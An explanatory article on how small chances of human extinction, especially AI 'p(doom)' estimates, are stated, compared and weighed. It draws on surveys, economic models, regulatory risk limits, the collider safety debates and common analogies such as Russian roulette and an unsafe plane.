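# How people express and understand small chances of human extinction

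## What does a 5% chance of human extinction mean?

Extinction risk is the chance that all, or nearly all, humans die within a stated period. People who study it or warn about it usually give it as a percentage, which they explain by comparing it with boarding a faulty plane, playing Russian roulette or tossing several heads in a row. Many current figures concern artificial intelligence and are informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Others cover nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroids or all causes together.

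Estimates of the extinction risk from AI reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), replied: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both posts and a third from their colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and also gave no number. Coxon's post passed 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) notes that a similar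 resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million.

Inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but people outside took it as a safety warning, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The two groups understood the number differently partly because "probability" has more than one meaning.

### Frequency and degree of belief

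A probability can describe how often something happens. A fair die shows a three in about one-sixth of a long run of rolls. Weather forecasts work in a similar way. Any single day is either wet or dry, but we can count how many of the days given a 1 in 6 chance of rain were wet. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a data scientist's article about a figure in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), uses both examples to show that we can't count extinctions this way, because human extinction would happen only once and leave nobody to do the counting.

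A probability can also express someone's degree of belief, which is how confident they are that an event will happen. This doesn't require repeated trials. Someone with a 5% degree of belief in an event is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty. Two people can have different degrees of belief about the same event even if neither has made a counting error.

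Estimates of extinction risk are degrees of belief, though some draw on frequencies. Asteroid estimates draw on them most, because the moon preserves a record of past impacts. The French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used that record in 2022 to calculate that the chance of an extinction-level strike in the next century is about 1 in 300 million. Ord puts the risk at 1 in a million for asteroids and 1 in 10 for AI, which has no comparable record.

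The article suggests reading Ord's numbers as a ranking, with asteroids well below climate change (1 in 1,000) and climate change well below AI. Ord did offer them mainly as orders of magnitude, but a ranking alone leaves out too much. Someone who puts AI at 5% and someone who puts it at 0.05% might list every hazard in the same order and still disagree about how urgent any of them is.

Some public figures use these numbers even more loosely. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). He nevertheless puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%. According to a Chinese account, 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026), Hinton told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that he gave the number to convey that something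 extremely serious could really happen, not as a prediction. If so, the difference between 10% and 20% means little. Critics dispute whether such a feeling should be expressed as a number at all.

### Percentages, 1-in-N and odds

A 5% chance of human extinction is the same as a 1 in 20 chance, or odds of 19 to 1 against. Out of twenty equally likely futures, one would end in extinction. The 20 is the total number of futures, and the 19 is the number without extinction. Any probability *p* can be written as 1 in *N*, where *N* is 1/*p*, or as odds of (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1 against.

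| Percentage | 1-in-N form | Odds against |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 to 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 19 to 1 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 9 to 1 |
| 25% | 1 in 4 | 3 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 |

Journalists often write "odds" when they mean a percentage or a 1-in-N figure. Axios called the odds of AI catastrophe "chilling" and then listed 10% and 20%. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* restated 25% as "one-in-four odds", where a bookmaker would have said 3 to 1 against. The confusion does little harm with small chances. A reader who mistakes 1 in 20 for 20 to 1 against gets 4.8% instead of 5%. The error grows with the probability, so the same mistake turns 25% into 20% and 50% into 33%.

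### Which event?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied expert forecasts, found that many were too vague to score. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes his remedy, which was to tie each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. A degree of belief also has to belong to somebody, so a figure such as 5% means little until the reader knows the event, the period and whose belief it is. People tend to leave out all three when they repeat the number.

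Probably the best-known 5% estimate in the field comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, quotes the question, which was about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5%. The estimate is therefore for extinction or something comparably bad, with no time frame specified.

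The probability can vary greatly with the event being forecast. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts about disasters of different sizes. In the resulting report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median by 2050 is 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly. A sudden extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so these experts' probabilities for it can be no higher and are presumably lower.

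The word "catastrophic" has no fixed threshold either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if business continued as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Loss of control over AI is another distinct event. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in the week of Coxon's post, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported this as support for a warning about extinction. Christiano connects loss of control to extinction only loosely, saying that if people permanently lose control of a superintelligent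 AI, "then most people could die".

Reports of the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have strayed furthest from what he said. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, Amodei said "I really hate that term" and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. He had earlier given a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Neither statement mentions extinction. Amodei also gave the remaining 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves no room for a middling outcome and suggests that "really, really badly" covers a broad range of outcomes. TechRadar described the bad outcome as a "society-ending disaster". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop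 trusting the extinction math*, defined p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and then listed Amodei at 10–25%.

A writer can prevent this with one sentence. At the start of his post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says that he will use "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI.

### By when, and according to whom?

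Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later restated it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. The change is large, because a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would come to between 4% and 5% by the end of 2030. The 2030 date may have come from Coxon's "by the end of the decade", which had no probability attached.

Hinton's estimate of the probability has stayed roughly the same while the period it covers has shortened, which makes the claim much more urgent. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives his estimate as 10–20% within three decades. On the BBC in September 2026, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and said the danger, which had once seemed 30 to 50 years away, might be ten years away or less.

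Coverage of that BBC interview also shows how news reports can attribute a belief to the wrong person. 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese news report, credited the figure of more than 10% to Coxon. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, named the right researcher but changed "more than 10%" to "10%" in the headline.

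Survey results depend on who answers. Half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 5% or less, but the mean was 16.2% because some gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a slightly altered version of the question, the median fell in the 40–60% band. People who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample, and the changed wording may also have contributed to the higher figure.

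In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question, and their median answer was 10%. Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to have reached this figure independently, because their training data probably included published expert polls. A chatbot's answer of 10% therefore adds little evidence beyond the human estimates it may be repeating.

### Current estimates

Some figures come with a condition as well as a deadline. The highest estimate in Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, is from Marcus Williams of OpenAI and applies only if governments do not regulate AI and developers do not coordinate a slowdown. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is at the low end. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives his 2024 figure. Asked more recently, he gave no number and called doom "a lot less likely than a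 nuclear Holocaust".

| Whose estimate | Probability | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, 2026 | 70% | human extinction | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2026 | about 50% | human extinction | none given | Klainerman |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
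| Geoffrey Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | human extinction | coming decades | 字母榜 |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Axios |
| Panel of AI experts (median), mid-2026 | 5% if AI progress is rapid, 1% if slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity | by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI systems making forecasts, 2026 | under 5% | AI kills about a billion people | by 2050 | Harford |
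| Yann LeCun, 2024 | under 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity | none given | TechRadar |

Sorting the table by its second column alone would be misleading. The expert panel's 5% is further from Hubinger's 10% than it looks, because the panel's event is far milder than extinction and its deadline is fourteen years later. The AI forecasting systems put the chance of a billion deaths from AI by 2030 at under 0.5%, so the chance they imply for extinction from AI by then can be no higher.

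Older surveys, such as the 2023 survey of AI researchers and a 2022 forecasting tournament, still circulate, but they record what people thought before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. One older project helps to explain the spread in the table. In 2023, 22 people who disagreed about AI estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The worried group, all of them specialists, said 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts), said 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried group's estimate was more than 100 times the sceptics', even though both groups were asked about the same event and deadline.

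## Why is a chance of a few percent alarming?

A 5% chance of extinction is alarming mostly because the loss would be so large, even though extinction would probably not happen. A purely selfish person would have reason to worry too. People ignore 5% chances every day when little is at stake, and few carry an umbrella because of a 5% chance of rain.

### Expected deaths

The expected loss from a risk is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction has an expected loss of 83 million deaths, and a 5% chance, 415 million. Even 0.12%, the sceptics' estimate in the 2023 exercise on AI, gives about 10 million expected deaths if the catastrophe kills everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. A 5% chance of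 extinction therefore has an expected loss equal to nearly seven years of deaths at that rate.

One objection is that neither possible outcome involves 415 million deaths. There is a one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at the European physics laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of a disaster by the world's population.

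In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent answers de Rujula with two standard assumptions from risk analysis. The first is that a community should like a gamble no better than getting its average result for certain. People who buy insurance reason this way, accepting a small certain loss to avoid a larger uncertain one. The second is that killing a thousand people is at least a thousand times as bad as killing one. People's feelings often don't grow in proportion to the number of deaths, but few would defend that as a principle for deciding which risks to take. Together, the two assumptions imply that a 1% chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 1% of people for certain.

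### The risk to one person

Extinction would kill everyone, so a 5% chance of it is also a 5% chance of death for each person still alive at the time. By comparison, an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is roughly 1%. Bostrom puts the yearly chance of death for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country at 0.05–0.08%. A 5% extinction risk spread evenly over ten years would add about 0.5% a year, which is six to ten times the risk such a person already faces.

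This argument doesn't require concern for strangers or future generations. It depends on the period the estimate covers, because a 5% risk of extinction by 2100 adds little to the danger faced by someone who is now 70.

A very small chance of extinction can seem negligible to one person but still matter for the world as a whole. Kent notes that a chance of 1 in 50 million is about the same as a typical American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack, which hardly anyone worries about. If everyone in the world faces that chance of dying together, the expected loss at today's population is 166 deaths. A chance of a few percent is alarming by both measures, because the risk to each person is large and the expected number of deaths is enormous.

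### What removing the risk is worth

Governments put a price on small risks of death when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. American agencies use a "value of a statistical life" of about $10 million. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this value to extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than a year of American economic output per person, about $85,000, but it covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years or more. By the same calculation, removing a 5% risk is worth $500,000, though that figure is less reliable because economists derive the value of a statistical life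 from the way people treat much smaller risks.

It doesn't follow that society should spend $100,000 a person, because the spending might not work. In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to ordinary consumption is the product of three quantities:

effectiveness × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

An effectiveness of 0.01 means that 1% more spending lowers the extinction risk by 0.01% of its current level. The 180 is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of about $56,000. Jones presents both figures as cautious. A fuller version of the model assumes that spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output every year for a decade, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Neither result gives any weight to future generations. In some cases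 the best level of spending is zero, mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

Jones compares these figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a death rate of around 0.3%. He concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) finds the case for significant spending hard to dispute but points out that Jones doesn't specify who would spend the money. The effectiveness figure is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody has measured how much a given sum lowers the chance of extinction.

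### Permanence

A 5% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity both have an expected death toll of 415 million. Many people would still consider extinction the worse threat, because after the catastrophe more than seven billion people would be left to rebuild.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to say that the greatest difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could support it for perhaps another billion years. Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* that people usually learn to manage a danger by surviving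 a few disasters, but nobody would survive extinction to learn from it.

Kent tries to put a number on the lost future. If 10 billion people live at any time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, then

10 billion × 1 billion ÷ 100 = 10<sup>17</sup> future lives.

That is ten million times the number of people alive today, and a 1% chance of losing that many lives means an expected loss of 10<sup>15</sup>. Kent admits that the calculation is crude and raises the question of who bears the loss, since people who never exist cannot miss anything. Philosophers who take what Bostrom calls a "person-affecting perspective" consider only the interests of people who already exist, so they would not count these future lives.

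The argument can also justify too much. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom values a cut in existential risk of "one millionth of one percentage point" at more than a hundred million human lives. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's concern for future generations but is "extremely uneasy" about policymakers taking such a calculation literally. If they did, almost any reduction in extinction risk would outweigh almost anything else a government could do. A 5% risk is reason enough to worry even if we count only the people already alive.

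### The risks regulators tolerate

Regulators have long set limits on how much danger is acceptable. These limits use different units, so a yearly limit for one worker can't be compared directly with a chance of human extinction this century.

| Hazard | Limit | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Work in Britain | 1 in 1,000 | one worker's chance of death, per year |
| Industrial risk to the British public | 1 in 10,000 | one person's chance of death, per year |
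| Industrial accident in Britain that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | the accident, per year |
| Damage to an American reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 | one reactor, per year |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | about 1 in a billion | each kind of failure, per flight hour |

The British limits come from the Health and Safety Executive, which treats them as the highest tolerable risks. Companies must still reduce risks below these limits where they reasonably can. The regulator considers a risk broadly acceptable only at around 1 in a million a year. The reactor figure is a goal of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and core damage does not necessarily kill anyone.

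A 5% extinction risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 1,950 a year. That is within the British limit for a single worker's risk of death, but about five times the limit for a member of the public, who isn't paid to take the risk. It also exceeds the limit for an accident that kills 50 people, and extinction would kill over 150 million times as many.

If the 5% applies to the next ten years, the yearly risk rises to about 1 in 195 and exceeds every yearly limit in the table. The hourly risk is about 6 in 10 million, nearly 600 times the limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure.

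Kent extends one such policy to the whole population. Britain's radiation protection board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below 1 in a million a year. The group most at risk was typically a few to a few hundred people, and Kent takes five deaths as a representative toll. If the tolerable chance shrinks in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that would kill six billion people, the world's population at the time, should have a yearly chance far below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. Kent acknowledges the objection that such a strict standard could halt many human activities, but thinks this objection is premature until someone identifies specific cases.

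Some physicists have proposed a looser standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent puts that threshold at about 1 in a billion a year. He finds the reasoning weak, because an unavoidable danger doesn't normally justify imposing an avoidable one. A company that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that far more die of old age. A 5% risk spread over a century would exceed even this threshold by a factor of about 500,000.

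In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton was quoted as saying that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the same project, later suggested that Compton had made the figure up, since the calculations had ruled the catastrophe out. A 3% chance is 10,000 times larger than the reported limit.

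### Accepting a risk for its benefits

People who would accept some extinction risk from a technology argue that it may also save or improve lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk faster economic growth would justify.

In the simplest version, advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. For them, a 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% they gain, so they should use the AI. As they grow richer, they value life more, and once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the loss equals the gain and they should stop. If the risk were 2% a year, the loss would start at 12%, which is more than the gain, so they should never begin.

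When to stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a total extinction risk of 1 in 3. At 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. At 3, they should stop when the total risk reaches 2%.

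Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or delivers its benefits. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a few percent chance of extinction, because money can add only so much wellbeing. Longer lives justify a much higher chance, since people are then trading one risk of death against another.

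Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and the models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, which could lead them to accept less risk.

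Bostrom reaches much higher figures by concentrating on longer lives. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, life expectancy rises if

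(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom then considers a delay during which safety research lowers the risk. When the initial risk is high, waiting often increases people's life expectancy, though the best delay is usually less than ten years.

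Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. The objection about consent also applies to Jones's models, because calculating the best gamble for a typical person doesn't give anyone the right to take it on everybody's behalf.

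Other people would take the risk for knowledge. In the February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, said his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2%. If the catastrophe were extinction, that chance would mean an expected 166 million deaths.

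Some readers mistook this for an estimate of the danger from AI. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that he had only said how much risk he would accept. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction, which he also put at about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

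A forum post, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, argues against nearly all bargains that accept a risk of extinction in exchange for large benefits. Anyone who accepts such a risk whenever the benefits seem large enough will probably do so again, and repeated gambles almost guarantee eventual extinction. The post makes exceptions for a technology that lowers the total risk and for one that prevents a fate worse than extinction. One commenter replied that AI might be the last gamble, because success could make the world safe enough to avoid further ones.

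None of these benefits makes a risk negligible. Kent points out that anyone who argues that an experiment's benefits justify its dangers has conceded that the dangers need justifying.

### When is a chance small enough to ignore?

In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying in the next 24 hours and gives it no thought. A 1% chance is a hundred times Buffon's threshold.

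Buffon's rule lets people dismiss a large risk by dividing it into short periods. A 5% risk spread over a century comes to about 1 in 700,000 a day, so someone who applied the rule to each day separately would ignore the risk every day. A threshold makes sense only if it applies to the whole risk that a decision creates.

More recent philosophers have defended ignoring tiny chances without relying on Buffon's figure. Nicholas Smith argues that decisions, like engineering, need a margin of tolerance, so for any decision there is some probability below which a rational person can ignore an outcome. Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, because they could otherwise ruin themselves pursuing huge but extremely unlikely rewards.

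A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging illustrates a problem with acting on tiny chances of huge payoffs. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. You put the chance that this is true at one in a quadrillion. The stranger can keep raising the promised amount until your expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. A person who always follows expected value would then hand over the wallet.

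People can reasonably suspect a trick when someone multiplies a millionth of a percentage point by trillions of future lives, but not when the chance is a few percent. Homeowners sensibly insure against fires that are much less likely than that.

The true chance of extinction might still be far lower than the people who warn of it believe. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff looked for a starting estimate that didn't depend on their arguments. He collected events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble and calculated how often they had led to extinction or something comparable. The weighted average was 6.7% when the comparison was with species dying out after a more capable species appeared, but no figure exceeded 0.056% when it was with known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovae.

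Different ways of combining the comparisons gave chances of extinction from AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff concluded that the risk is not a case of Pascal's mugging and that most of the comparisons don't support a chance above 50%. He calls the exercise rough, and the result depends heavily on whether AI is more like a new species or an asteroid. Even so, the lowest estimate is not below Buffon's threshold.

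### The collider dispute

Physicists have argued over much smaller chances of destroying the world. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that its collisions might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind until they consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and two groups also used astronomy to calculate how large the risk could be.

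Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space. If these could start the process, the Moon might not have survived for 4.5 billion years, and astronomers would see more exploding stars. From the observed rate of those explosions, Arnon Dar and colleagues calculated that RHIC had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of rapidly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years of operation. Wit Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon and calculated upper limits from 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on their assumptions.

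Kent multiplied these limits by the world population of six billion. Dar's limit allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and Busza's weakest limit for up to 60,000. Kent argued that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The expected loss would be below one death only if the chance was less than about 1 in 6 billion.

Kent stressed that these were upper limits and that the true risk could well be zero. But an upper limit is reassuring on its own only if people would accept a risk that large. Busza and colleagues originally described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they recalculated the limits and withdrew any judgement about what was acceptable. Dar and colleagues had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. If each run had a 1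 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth, the collider would more likely than not destroy it at some point.

In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent explained why scientists may misjudge such cases. In everyday research they often dismiss an idea with a 1% chance of being right, but when they are trying to rule out a global catastrophe, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high".

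CERN avoided numbers when critics suggested that its Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, reports that CERN instructed its officials to call the probability zero rather than very small. At a 2008 talk by the CERN theorist John Ellis, an audience member praised him for "very wisely" never using the word "probability", and Ellis replied, "Absolutely." The questioner reasoned that critics could make any number look unacceptable when the possible loss was the whole planet.

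CERN's chief scientist, Jos Engelen, had a better defence. He argued that quantum mechanics gives a pen a tiny chance of falling through a table, although nobody has ever seen it happen, and that the public might misunderstand a physicist who admitted that such a chance wasn't exactly zero. Johnson replies that the critics based their worry on a specific theory under which the collider could produce black holes, not on freak quantum events.

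Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety paper, said in a talk that if the collider could make dangerous black holes, the chance that a certain kind of white dwarf star would have survived was below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Johnson argues that nobody can be that sure of the reasoning behind such a figure. He cites research suggesting that up to 1 in 100 papers in the life sciences may contain errors serious enough to justify retraction. The safety case for colliders had also changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. If the safety argument contained a mistake, the collider could still be safe, but the 10<sup>−40</sup> figure would no longer be justified.

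Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI is at least five million times Dar's limit for RHIC. Hubinger was estimating the risk itself, whereas Dar's figure was an upper limit on a risk that the physicists thought was zero. However, the collider limits draw on billions of years of evidence from the Moon and stars, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

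## Are the plane and Russian roulette comparisons fair?

Both comparisons are fair about the size of the risk, since a 10% chance of death is enormous for any flight. They are much weaker guides to what anyone should do, because a passenger can refuse to board, and Russian roulette offers nothing comparable to the benefits people expect from AI.

### Russian roulette and Ord's 1 in 6

In Russian roulette, a player puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger once at their own head, with a 1 in 6 (about 17%) chance of dying. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the cosmologist Martin Rees called the game a "blazingly foolish" gamble unless the player places very little value on their own life. *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse, 2020) quotes that passage in an interview with Toby Ord, who also gives a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe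 within a hundred years. A review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sums up Ord's argument by saying that humanity "cannot carry on playing Russian roulette".

The comparisons use matching odds for different kinds of events. Ord's 1 in 6 is the chance of existential catastrophe, in which either everyone dies or civilization collapses and never recovers, so his chance of extinction alone must be lower. Rees had given civilization a 1 in 2 chance of collapse this century, which sounds far gloomier. Ord told Lofthouse that Rees was including collapses that people might recover from, and that Rees would probably put extinction below 1 in 6.

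The revolver comparison also makes Ord's estimate sound more precise than he intended. If an estimate is accurate only to the nearest power of ten, 1 in 6 could mean anything from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 2. The data scientist's article *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* suggests that the figure works well in public argument because people might ignore 1 in 100, while 1 in 3 might cause panic or sound like raving.

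The chance in Russian roulette stays the same however worried the player is, but Ord's estimate is based on people taking the danger seriously and acting to reduce it. If they carry on as usual, he puts the chance at about 1 in 3, the same as playing with two bullets in a six-chamber revolver.

Russian roulette with a standard six-chamber revolver carries a one-in-six chance of death, or about 17%, which doesn't match other estimates. A 10% chance would need ten chambers and a 5% chance would need twenty, so calling a 5% risk "Russian roulette" more than triples it.

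### The plane

The plane comparison is older than the current argument about AI. In 2017 the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan said that a 5% chance of catastrophic or worse warming, which people may dismiss as small, equals a 1 in 20 chance that the plane you are about to board will crash. Monroe, in *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential "Existential" Threats*, quotes him adding that we would never board such a plane but "are willing to send our children and grandchildren".

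The best-known AI version of the plane comparison comes from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin's March 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, which is unrelated to Jones's economics paper of the same name. They run the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the harms of digital products. They told their audience that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because of our inability to control AI, then asked them to imagine that half the engineers who made a plane gave it a 10% chance of going down with everybody on board. When Raskin repeated the comparison on NBC that month, interviewer Lester Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!", according to a transcript, *Video Link*. The Center's page on the talk says it has had 3.6 million views.

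Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made the plane comparison without a number. At a conference in September 2023, he asked whether people would board a plane that nobody had ever tested, and complained that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems", as Fortune (2023) reported.

Axios updated the comparison in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger's post. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. This version is closer to Hubinger's warning, which came from inside a company building the technology and was mainly about systems more powerful than today's. But it is also a weaker comparison, because a warning about future aircraft gives passengers no reason to get off today's plane.

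### Did half of AI researchers say 10%?

The figure in the talk comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. It gave each person a random selection of questions and received 738 responses, some of them partial. One question was about the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10%.

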